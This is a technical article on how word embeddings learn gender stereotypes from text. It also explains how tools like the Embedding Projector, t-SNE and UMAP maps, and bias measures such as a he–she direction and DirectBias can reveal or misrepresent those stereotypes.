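# Using embedding visualisation tools to find and reduce biases learned from text

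## How word embeddings learn skewed associations from text

A word embedding maps each word in a vocabulary to a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, called the corpus, using only which other words occur near each word and how often. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. This gives software a rough substitute for meaning, and engineers have used it in web search, CV parsing and sentiment analysis.

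Word embeddings learn stereotypes about groups of people from text, along with the meanings of words. Embedding visualisation tools can help a practitioner spot these unwanted associations before building a product on the vectors. Some tools draw the vectors as a map in two or three dimensions, some list the words nearest to a chosen word, and some place words between two groups such as "he" and "she". Knowing how the associations got there helps in interpreting these views. The program does not learn them by counting how often "nurse" appears next to "female".

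### From a corpus to vectors

A corpus is usually a collection of separate documents. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) gives websites, newspaper articles and Wikipedia entries as typical examples. Many older language programs treated each word only as an index in a vocabulary, so "nurse" was no more similar to "doctor" than to "gravel".

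Two families of software made the alternative popular. The first was word2vec, from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two designs for it. Continuous bag of words (CBOW) predicts a word from the words around it, ignoring their order. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. The context window is the stretch of text that counts as surrounding a word. In the paper's skip-gram experiments, it reached up to ten words on either side, and nearer words counted for more.

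Predicting a word exactly would mean scoring the whole vocabulary every time, which is slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced that with an easier task, negative sampling, in which the program only has to tell real neighbours from random ones. For skip-gram it goes roughly like this:

1. Every word gets two vectors with arbitrary starting values, one for its appearances in the middle of the window and one for its appearances as a neighbour.
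2. The window slides along the corpus. A sentence such as "the nurse checked her chart" yields the pairs nurse–checked, nurse–her, nurse–chart and so on.
3. For each real pair, the program draws a few random words as false neighbours: 5 to 20 for a small corpus, 2 to 5 for a large one.
4. It adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the vector for "nurse" points more towards the real neighbour's vector and less towards the random ones.

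After a great many repetitions the middle-word vectors become the embedding. Nobody has told the program what a nurse is.

The same paper added two refinements that matter for anyone inspecting the result. Very common words carry little information, so the program skips each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up one thousandth of the text, as a common pronoun might, loses nine in ten of its occurrences. The program also joins words that occur together unusually often, so "New York Times" becomes a single term with its own vector, while "this is" stays two words.

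GloVe, from Stanford, starts from a table instead of a moving window. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first count how often each word occurs near each other word across the whole corpus, then fit vectors to the logarithms of those counts. Pairs that occur often get more weight, up to a ceiling, and pairs that never occur get none. Their motivating example compares the company of "ice" with that of "steam" in six billion words of text:

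| Nearby word | Probability near "ice" divided by probability near "steam" |
|---|---|
| solid | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.085 |
| water | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.96 |

Words can be compared by the ratio of their probability of appearing near "ice" to their probability of appearing near "steam". This ratio is high for "solid", low for "gas", and close to one for "water", which often appears near both, and "fashion", which rarely appears near either. Because GloVe fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" comes to reflect these ratios. In the same way, the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" reflects which words appear more often with each, whether the reason is biology, grammar or prejudice.

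Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, treat the two methods as learning from the same evidence, how often pairs of words co-occur. The vectors approximately encode the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often two words occur together divided by how often they would if each occurred independently of the other. The division corrects for how common each word is.

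### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. On the project page for Google's *word2vec*, a search for the neighbours of "france" returns Spain at 0.679, Belgium at 0.666 and the Netherlands at 0.652, with Germany further down at 0.563. The printout heads this column "Cosine distance", which is misleading, since a higher number there means a closer word.

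The example below shows the arithmetic using invented vectors of three numbers each, instead of the hundreds in a real word vector.

| Word | Vector | Similarity with "she" | Similarity with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.28 | 1 |
| she | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | −0.28 |
| nurse | (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.744 | −0.024 |
| receptionist | (−0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.576 | 0 |
| engineer | (0.48, 0.6, −0.64) | −0.024 | 0.744 |

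All five vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For "nurse" and "she" that is (−0.48 × −0.8) + (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.64 × 0) = 0.384 + 0.36 = 0.744. For "nurse" and "he" the first product changes sign, so the total is −0.384 + 0.36 = −0.024. The example exaggerates the difference between "he" and "she". In a trained embedding their vectors are quite similar, because the two words fit into many of the same sentences, and no single coordinate is likely to represent gender as neatly as the first one does here.

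### Why "male nurse" is the common phrase

Counting phrases can mislead as a way to find gender associations in text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Those counts would wrongly suggest that nursing is the more masculine of the two occupations.

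People leave the expected unsaid, so how often they write about something differs from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this gap "reporting bias" ("bias" here means a distorted frequency, which need not involve a stereotype). In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by about fifteen to one. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles.

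Gordon and Van Durme trace part of this skew to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Writers mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Similarly, they write "male nurse" to mark an exception to what the reader would otherwise assume. A high count for the phrase is therefore evidence that most people picture a nurse as a woman.

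In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, the vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words than to the male ones, which matches the stereotype.

### How the association gets in anyway

Part of the explanation is that "nurse" occurs near gendered words, as in the phrase "male nurse" or in news stories where a nurse finished "her" shift or "she" declined to comment. The rest is indirect, through words that occur near both "nurse" and the female words. Suppose "midwife" often occurs near both "nurse" and "she". Training pulls the vectors for "nurse" and "she" towards the neighbour-vector of "midwife", so they draw closer together even if no sentence in the corpus contains both.

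Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, analysed the gender associations of occupations in a skip-gram embedding of English Wikipedia. For each occupation, they rebuilt a list of its associations with every possible neighbouring word, then calculated how much each neighbour contributed to the occupation's female or male lean. For "nurse", the five largest contributions on the female side came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina", rather than from "she" or "woman". The five largest on the male side came from "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician".

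Words can also influence each other's vectors through neighbours of neighbours. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde, 2019) gives the example of "Party" and "Government" in a British corpus. The two nouns share few neighbours, since "communist" often describes the first and "British" the second, but "communist" and "British" both occur with words like "authorities". To test whether skip-gram uses such indirect links, the researchers generated artificial word pairs in which they controlled every overlap. Some target words had no neighbours in common, but their neighbours shared neighbours. Skip-gram gave these words practically identical vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 1.0 after rounding. Target words with neither kind of overlap averaged 0.21. A plain table of weighted co-occurrence counts gave a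 similarity of zero in both cases. The test shows that skip-gram uses indirect links, but real text never separates them this cleanly from direct ones, so the test does not measure how much they contribute to the position of "nurse".

Embeddings can associate two words even if they never occur in the same sentence in the training text. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, for example, the twelve months form a circle. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together and trained again, and the circle remained when the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also varies with the time of year. They did not test gender, but if occupations behave like months, deleting the sentences that contain both "nurse" and "she" would leave much of the association between them intact.

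Direct co-occurrence can be better evidence than indirect evidence. Rekabsaz and colleagues measured how often occupations co-occur with a list of gendered words, corrected for how common each word is, and compared the direct and indirect measures with the share of women in US occupations. For skip-gram, the direct measure had the higher rank correlation, at 0.66 against 0.55 on one set of 40 occupations and 0.67 against 0.59 on another of 96. They attribute this to words like "midwife" and "matron", which bring in ideas that have little to do with gender. With GloVe the advantage mostly vanished, with the direct measure at 0.56 against 0.60 on the smaller set and 0.42 against 0.39 on the larger. The raw count of a phrase is misleading, however, when people use the phrase mainly to mark exceptions.

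Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "male" falls on the female side of a line running from the male words to the female words, though less far along than "female" does. They guess that phrases such as "male nurse" are the cause.

### When a skew is a bias

In the invented example, "nurse" is more similar to "she" than to "he" by 0.744 − (−0.024) = 0.768. This difference is a skew, which measures how much more strongly a word is associated with one group than with another. A bias is a skew that someone has judged unwanted for a particular use.

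Many skews are correct because they follow from a word's definition. "Queen" should be nearer the female words and "brother" nearer "man" because both words are defined by gender. "Receptionist" is not, so its lean towards "she" arguably should not be there, though that depends on the task. A historian studying how newspapers wrote about office work needs that lean intact, while a company matching applicants to vacancies has good reason to remove it. Two words that lean the same way can also be similar for reasons unrelated to gender. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would belong together even if neither did.

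The same vector arithmetic can produce both appropriate and stereotyped word pairs, so people have to judge which are which. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to generate 150 pairs of words related to each other as "she" is to "he", and showed each pair to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least half the workers found 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as queen–king and sister–brother. At least half saw a gender stereotype in 29, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

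A biased embedding can cause two kinds of harm when it is used. One is demeaning portrayal, where a system presents a group in a degrading or stereotyped way. The title of the Bolukbasi paper gives an example, in which the embedding's arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The other is unequal treatment, where some people miss out on a benefit. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory held 127 nearly identical student pages. If the vectors place computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that uses them could rank John's page above Mary's even when the pages differ only in the name.

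### The embedding most early studies inspected

Much of the early evidence comes from a single file of word2vec vectors, which Google trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and released. The file covers 3 million words and phrases, each represented by 300 numbers. Cultural Cartography, a text-analysis project that documents the file, quotes Mikolov as saying that the vectors were trained with CBOW, although readers often assume skip-gram. He also said that training took about nine hours and used three random words as negative examples for each real one.

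The full vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, such as "Yangtze_River", "Yangtze_river", "Yangtze" and "Yangtse", each with its own vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent terms and kept 26,377 after discarding long terms and any with capitals, digits or punctuation.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" found gender stereotypes in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, even though the text was written largely by professional journalists. A GloVe embedding trained on web pages had similar stereotypes. The paper ranked occupations from most female to most male in each embedding, and the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.81.

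Both of these are static embeddings, so a word has the same vector wherever it appears. "Man" has one vector for the noun, the exclamation "oh man!" and the verb in "man the station". "Nurse" has one vector for the hospital worker and the verb meaning "breastfeed", and the verb may explain a little of the word's association with women. A contextual embedding is a vector computed for a word or passage from the text around it, so it changes with the sentence. Large language models use contextual embeddings.

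Newer models still reflect co-occurrence patterns. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle of months inside large language models. Text's tendency to omit what people take for granted also still affects these models, though less simply. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that pre-trained language models are better at judging the plausibility of common but seldom-mentioned things, but also tend to overestimate the plausibility of very rare ones.

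## Browsing an embedding with maps and lists of nearest words

People can't spot a stereotype by reading the raw numbers in a file of word vectors, so browsing tools turn the vectors into maps and lists of nearest words. A pattern on a map needs checking before anyone relies on it, because maps discard most of the numbers in the vectors, while the lists use all of them.

The best-known tool of this kind is the Embedding Projector, a free web application from Google. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, describe informal interviews with engineers and researchers at the company about how they worked with embeddings. Three tasks came up repeatedly:

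- **Exploring neighbourhoods.** Users looked up the nearest neighbours of a point, and trusted a model more if those neighbours made sense.
- **Seeing the overall shape.** They wanted to find large clusters of related points.
- **Finding meaningful directions.** An example is the line from "man" to "woman".

The Embedding Projector supports three tasks. Users can explore a word's neighbours with lists of nearest words, view the embedding as a whole with maps, and look for directions with a custom axis that runs between two groups of words they name. Users do not seem to have asked for a way to find bias, but a stereotype can turn up in any of these tasks.

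### A session in the Projector

The user starts by uploading two text files, one with a vector on each line and one with the matching words. TensorFlow's *TensorBoard*, a guide to the copy of the Projector inside Google's machine learning software, explains that only the order of the lines links the two files. If one word is missing from the second file, every later word gets the wrong vector, but the map still looks plausible. The user can quickly catch this by looking up a word with obvious neighbours, such as "france".

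The Projector then shows a rotating three-dimensional cloud of points. A user can search for a word and click its point to see its neighbours and their distances. On TensorFlow's live page, this list is headed "Nearest points in the original space", which means that the ranking uses the full vectors, not the points' positions on the screen.

For the five invented vectors used earlier, the lists for "nurse" and "engineer" would look like this, with cosine similarities:

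| Chosen word | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | receptionist (0.973) | she (0.744) | he (−0.024) | engineer (−0.280) |
| engineer | he (0.744) | she (−0.024) | nurse (−0.280) | receptionist (−0.397) |

Reading the two lists together makes the skew obvious. The skew is harder to see in a real vocabulary, where many medical words may be closer to "nurse" than either pronoun is, so the user has to look further down the list for gendered words such as "matron".

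A short list of neighbours can also hide one of a word's meanings. In a beginners' lesson, Google has students search 10,000 word2vec vectors in the Projector. The first neighbours of "orange" are other colours. "Juice" comes 14th, "prince" 17th (as in the Prince of Orange) and "peel" 18th. Someone who read only the top ten would conclude that the model had not learned that "orange" is also a fruit.

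The same lesson uses neighbours to work out what the training text covered. The 100 nearest neighbours of "boston" include many American cities and those of "paris" many European ones, but those of "tokyo" include travel hubs from around the world. Searches for first names mostly turn up English ones, more of them male than female, and only a few from other languages. The neighbours of "rosa" include "scrooge" and "mcduck", probably because Don Rosa drew Scrooge McDuck comics. A product that compared people by their first names would rely on very poor information about anyone called Rosa.

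Interpreting a missing word takes more care. "Seoul" does not appear, but the lesson uses a trimmed vocabulary, so the word's absence is weak evidence of how often the news mentioned the city.

After looking up a word, the user can isolate its neighbours, which hides everything else, and redraw the map from those points alone. The new map often looks different, because a map of the whole vocabulary has to show the biggest differences among all the words, such as those between surnames and verbs. With only a hundred occupations left, a smaller difference like gender is more likely to show up. Uploading a file that contains only occupations has the same effect.

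### Two views of the same five words

Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two is called dimensionality reduction, and it always loses something. The invented vectors have only three coordinates, so a flat plot has to leave out just one of them:

| Word | Plotted on coordinates 2 and 3 | Plotted on coordinates 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| he | (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| she | (0.6, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64) | (−0.48, 0.6) |
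| receptionist | (0.48, 0.8) | (−0.36, 0.48) |
| engineer | (0.6, −0.64) | (0.48, 0.6) |

In a plot of coordinates 2 and 3, "he" and "she" fall on the same point. "Nurse" is 0.64 above it and "engineer" 0.64 below, so each occupation is equally far from both pronouns and no gender skew is visible. In a plot of coordinates 1 and 2, "nurse" is 0.32 from "she" and 1.28 from "he", while "engineer" is 0.32 from "he" and 1.28 from "she". Both plots show the same vectors, but someone who saw only the first would wrongly report that the embedding had no gender skew.

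The second plot is also inaccurate. In the full space "nurse" is 0.72 from "she", more than twice as far as it appears.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which draws the Projector's opening view, chooses the plot by a fixed rule:

1. It subtracts the average vector from every vector, which centres the cloud on zero.
2. It finds the direction along which the words are most spread out, as measured by variance. This is the first principal component.
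3. It finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance, and continues in the same way.
4. It plots each word by its position along two or three of these directions. The Projector computes the first ten and lets the user pick.

The share of the total variance that a plot keeps is a rough measure of how much it shows. For the five invented words, the plot on coordinates 2 and 3 keeps 42%, and the one on coordinates 1 and 2 keeps 58%. PCA would find a tilted plane that keeps 99.8%, because the second coordinate barely varies. The first axis of that plane still mixes gender with type of work. "Nurse" and "receptionist" sit at one end and "engineer" at the other, with the pronouns a little further in. PCA finds the directions with the most variance, which need not match any concept people have named.

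Real word vectors are much harder to show accurately in two dimensions. *Single Training Dimension Selection for Word Embedding with PCA* (2019) applied PCA to an embedding with 1,000 dimensions and found that the variance dropped sharply only after about the hundredth component. The first component had 69.2 times the variance of the last. The last component must have less than the average share of the variance, which is 0.1%, so the first has less than 7% and the first two together have less than 14%. A flat map of this embedding therefore leaves out at least 86% of the variance, which could easily include a gender skew.

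PCA can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two words that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the embedding, but two that look close may not be. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 1,000 points over five faces of a hollow cube and flattened it with PCA. Four of the faces collapsed into the outline of a square.

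### t-SNE and UMAP

The other popular methods give up on overall distances and try to keep neighbours together. The older of the two is t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For each word i, the program turns the distances to all other words into probabilities: P(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σ²ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σ²ᵢ). Here d is the distance in the full space, and the sum runs over every word except i. Close neighbours get nearly all the probability.
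2. It adjusts the width σᵢ separately for each word, so that every word has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. It combines P(j|i) and P(i|j) into a single score for each pair.
4. It gives the words starting positions on the page and scores each pair there too, in proportion to 1 / (1 + distance²).
5. It moves the points in small steps to make the two sets of scores match. Putting close neighbours far apart carries the largest penalty.

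These steps explain why cluster sizes on a t-SNE map mean little. If every distance inside a cluster doubles, σ also doubles and the probabilities stay the same. A tight group of near-synonyms and a loose group of vaguely related words can therefore cover equal areas. *InfoClus* (2025) also warns that using a separate width for each point can produce counterintuitive distortions.

The gaps between clusters are also hard to interpret. A word at a distance of 5σ gets a weight of about 0.000004 before scaling, and a word at 10σ gets far less. Both weights are practically zero, so they do almost nothing to make the program place the second word further away than the first. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Topic Models and Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2023) states that distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot "allow no interpretation". If female names and engineering terms land at opposite edges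 of the map, that alone is not evidence of a stereotype.

Bergam and colleagues prove the stronger result that the map cannot show how separate two clusters are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula in step 1 by the same factor, which cancels out. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two groups of words and 9 between them, so words in different groups are three times as far apart as words in the same group. Adding 1,000 gives squared distances of 1,001 and 1,009. The distances are then 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of only 0.4%, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters.

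Bergam and colleagues used this trick on a real dataset of 2,638 cells to build an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters but a nearly indistinguishable map. Each cell kept its neighbours in the same order, so a ranked list of them would have been the same for both datasets. A reader could have identified the impostor from the distances printed next to the list.

Distances in high-dimensional data tend to become nearly equal, and this makes t-SNE maps unstable. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of a two-cluster dataset destroyed the clusters on the map. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others. In practice, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A name whose vector is far from those of all other names could therefore look ordinary on the map.

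Maps can also show clusters that don't exist in the data. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat sheet, and t-SNE produced a map with clumps separated by gaps. On two common quality measures, this map scored nearly the same as a perfect one.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is newer and works similarly. It links each word to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, gives closer neighbours stronger links, and then arranges the points so that linked words attract each other and unlinked words repel. Raising the number of neighbours makes the map reflect more of the overall structure. A second setting, the minimal distance, controls how tightly points can pack. UMAP's developers meant to fix the problem of uninterpretable gaps, but measurements suggest it still distorts distances heavily.

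### How wrong the maps are

The best measurements of how much these maps distort data come from biology, where researchers use the same methods to map cells by their gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and on t-SNE and UMAP maps. On average, the two lists shared fewer than about 14 cells. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest was 4 to 200 times larger on the map than in the full data. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

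Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, disagreed. They accepted that the maps distort distances, and in their own tests on three datasets, fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours on the map were its true neighbours. But the neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map correctly indicated the cell's type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for two-dimensional PCA. Some of the cell types had come from clustering, which could have inflated the maps' scores, so the team repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

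Both sides can be right, because they measured different things. A t-SNE map is fairly good at showing where broad groups of words lie, but poor at showing exactly which words are closest to each other. Questions about bias often depend on exact distances between a few words, such as whether "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and the neighbour list gives those distances directly.

Maps of text also show many false neighbours. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) used t-SNE to map 21 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Only 6.2% of the nearest neighbours on the map were also nearest neighbours in the full 768 dimensions. Neighbours on the map still predicted a paper's discipline correctly 62.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for neighbours in the full space. On a sample of one million abstracts, t-SNE kept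 12.5% of the true neighbours and UMAP kept 2.8%. These figures are for vectors of whole abstracts and may differ for single words.

Some newer software shows the distortion on the map. The Gap Index of Ros and colleagues divides the plot into triangles with words at their corners, compares each triangle's share of the total area on the map with its share in the full space, and colours stretched areas red and compressed ones blue. This reveals the false gaps in the flat-sheet example. It may work less well on word vectors, because in very high dimensions the original triangles can all have similar areas, so the colours mostly reflect how crowded each part of the map is.

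### What newer tools add

Labelling thousands of points by hand is impractical, so newer tools do it automatically. WizMap (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023), from Georgia Tech and Apple, handles millions of points in a web browser. It divides the map into squares, each of those into four smaller squares, and so on. It labels each square with words that are unusually common in its texts compared with those elsewhere. The labels become more specific as the user zooms in. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop. Users can also overlay one group of points on another, or animate the map over time.

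Apple's Embedding Atlas adds charts and a table of metadata, meaning facts about each item such as its date or country. Selecting part of a chart filters the map, and selecting part of the map filters the charts. Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Atlas*, report smooth animation, at 60 frames a second, with up to 4 million points. In their example, an imagined analyst studies 196,630 wine reviews and sees from a bar chart of countries, before using the map, that most of the wines come from the United States. When a corpus has good metadata, counting is often the quickest way to find an imbalance.

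Automatic labels can make a doubtful cluster seem real. Embedding Atlas finds clusters on the finished two-dimensional map by locating peaks in point density and cutting off the sparse areas around them. Ren, Hohman and Moritz (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections*, argue that this method matches what people see and runs in a fraction of a second, but they acknowledge that it does not faithfully represent clusters in the original data. If UMAP has split one group of documents in two, the tool will label both halves. Neither the WizMap paper nor the Embedding Atlas paper includes a user study, so it is unclear how often the labels mislead people.

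The ten-year-old Projector was still online in September 2026 and now also offers UMAP, though it runs t-SNE and UMAP on only a sample of a large file. Development appears slow. In May 2026, Google's package listing for TensorBoard, which includes the Projector, showed no version newer than July 2025. Embedding Atlas looks more active, with a new launch in March 2026 on Product Hunt, a site for announcing software. WizMap dates from 2023, so it is worth checking when its code last changed before depending on it.

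### Mapping the documents

A skewed embedding usually starts with a skewed corpus, and the same tools can map the corpus itself, with each point representing a document instead of a word. A language model turns each document into a vector, t-SNE or UMAP reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and the user colours the points by known attributes such as source, year or author.

González-Márquez and colleagues coloured their PubMed map by the gender of each paper's first author, which they inferred from first names. Women were the first authors of 49.6% of healthcare papers, but their share was 33.9% in a cluster on financial management and 68.1% in one on patient care. In surgery, women were the first authors of 24.4% of papers overall, but 61.1% in a cluster on veterinary surgery. A table of disciplines would probably have hidden these differences, because few people would think to list veterinary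 surgery separately.

The inference from names worked for only 62.3% of the first authors whose first names were available, and it relied on American data, so the results lean towards Western authors. A corpus map made this way may be least informative about the groups that the corpus covers worst.

Users can judge how much of a corpus deals with a topic by counting the documents, but not by the area they cover on the map, since t-SNE evens out density. *A Large Language Model–Powered Map of Metabolomics Research* counted 8,981 papers in analytical chemistry, 277 in nephrology and 76 in sports science and medicine. Whether sports science is under-represented also depends on what the corpus is supposed to represent, such as all published research or the questions that users of a product will ask.

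Missing dialects are harder to find because few corpora record the dialect of each document. One can collect a reference sample in the dialect, embed it with the same model and overlay it on the map of the corpus, which WizMap supports. Areas where the sample has many points and the corpus has few suggest writing that the corpus lacks. The model may group documents by subject rather than dialect, so the sample should cover subjects similar to those in the corpus.

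The form of a text can produce clusters. González-Márquez and colleagues removed 27,000 abstracts that broke off mid-sentence, because these clustered together regardless of topic. Papers on COVID-19 also formed an island on the map, so the researchers checked it by counting neighbours in all 768 dimensions of the full vectors. They found that 80.6% of the nearest neighbours of COVID papers were also about COVID. The equivalent figure for HIV/AIDS papers was 63.9%. The count confirmed that the COVID papers were grouped together in the full vectors and measured how isolated they were, which could not be read from the island's position on the map.

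## Scoring words against groups of people

A list of nearest words shows what surrounds one word at a time. Testing whether job titles in general lean towards men or women requires scoring all of them in the same way. The usual approach is to draw a line through the embedding from one group's words to the other's and measure where each job title falls along it. This line is called a group direction, and the words that define its ends are called seed words.

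### Turning a suspicion into an axis

The Embedding Projector has a Custom view for this, in which the user types one search for each end of the axis. As Smilkov and colleagues describe it, the program averages the vectors of all the words that match each search, then subtracts one average from the other to get the axis. A search can be a regular expression, a pattern that can match several exact words, so one end can combine "she", "woman" and "her". A plain search for "he" may also match "she" and "the".

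The view works for any contrast, not only for groups of people. In a collection of short email replies, it showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks.

A word's place on the axis is its projection:

position(w) = (w · g) / ‖g‖,

where w is the word's vector and g is the difference between the two averages. For the five invented vectors used earlier, "she" minus "he" is (−1.6, 0, 0), which gives these positions:

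| Word | Position on the he–she axis |
|---|---|
| she | 0.80 |
| nurse | 0.48 |
| receptionist | 0.36 |
| engineer | −0.48 |
| he | −0.80 |

These positions contain the same information as the skew. When all the vectors have length 1, a word's skew is its position multiplied by the distance between "she" and "he". For "nurse", this gives 0.48 × 1.6 = 0.768, the same skew as before.

A gender axis puts "queen" and "nurse" on the same side, although only "queen" is female by definition. To separate such words, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a vertical axis to their plot. This axis was learned from examples and places words with a gender in their definition below a horizontal line and all other words above it. A reader looking for stereotypes can then focus on words above the line that are far to the left or right.

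### A gender direction from ten pairs

A single pair of words is an unreliable way to define gender. "Grandmother" minus "grandfather" should equal "gal" minus "guy", but it doesn't, partly because "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Each pair also has its own associations, and random variation in word counts adds noise.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), five of nouns for people (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy, mother–father and daughter–son), the names Mary–John, and female–male. They subtracted the vectors within each pair, then applied principal component analysis to the ten differences. They used the first component, the direction the differences have most in common, as the gender direction.

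This makes sense only if the ten differences point in roughly the same direction. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a Python library, repeats the calculation on the same Google News vectors. The first principal component accounts for 60.5% of the variance and the second for 12.7%. With ten random vectors the shares would decline gradually, so the pairs have something in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested each pair against people's ideas of gender. Crowd workers listed words they considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words they associated with gender stereotypes, such as "sewing". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list, then checked whether each word was closer to the female or the male member of a pair.

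| Pair | Correct for definitions | Correct for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

The pairs are good at sorting words by gender, but most of them sort words stereotypically associated with a gender about as well as words gendered by definition. A word's position therefore cannot show whether the word leans towards one gender because of its meaning or because of a stereotype.

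### Comparing the axis with people's judgements

For their first tests, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the she–he axis, because both pronouns are common and have few other meanings. The occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those closest to "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. Some of these links are still present in newer models. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that popular models differ in how strongly they associate professions with gender, but tend to agree on some, including nurse, homemaker and socialite.

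Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, as a check on whether the axis matched people's views. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions on the axis, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. This is moderate agreement, well below the 0.81 between the word2vec and GloVe rankings. The axis seems to measure something stable in written English, but a word's position on it is only a rough guide to whether people would call the association a stereotype.

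The same direction can also generate pairs of words without the user naming any occupations. The program scores every pair of words x and y by

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

A pair scores highly if the step from y to x is nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The distance limit keeps the angle between x and y to 60 degrees or less, so that the two words have related meanings. This rule produced the 150 pairs described earlier, including the 29 stereotyped ones. It cannot return the same word on both sides, which later led to a dispute about how much bias such pairs show.

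### One number for a whole embedding

A team choosing between embeddings may want a single score for each. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed DirectBias, which averages how strongly a set of words leans in either direction:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over every word w in N.

N is a set of words that should be neutral for the application, |N| is the number of words in it, and g is the gender direction. The vertical bars around the cosine remove its sign, so a female lean in one word does not cancel a male lean in another. The user chooses c, which sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean. With c = 0, every word that leans at all counts as 1. This might suit university admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

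For the three invented occupations, with c = 1, DirectBias is (0.48 + 0.36 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.44. Bolukbasi and colleagues got 0.08 for 327 real occupations in the Google News embedding, which they took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. A rerun with Responsibly gave 0.073.

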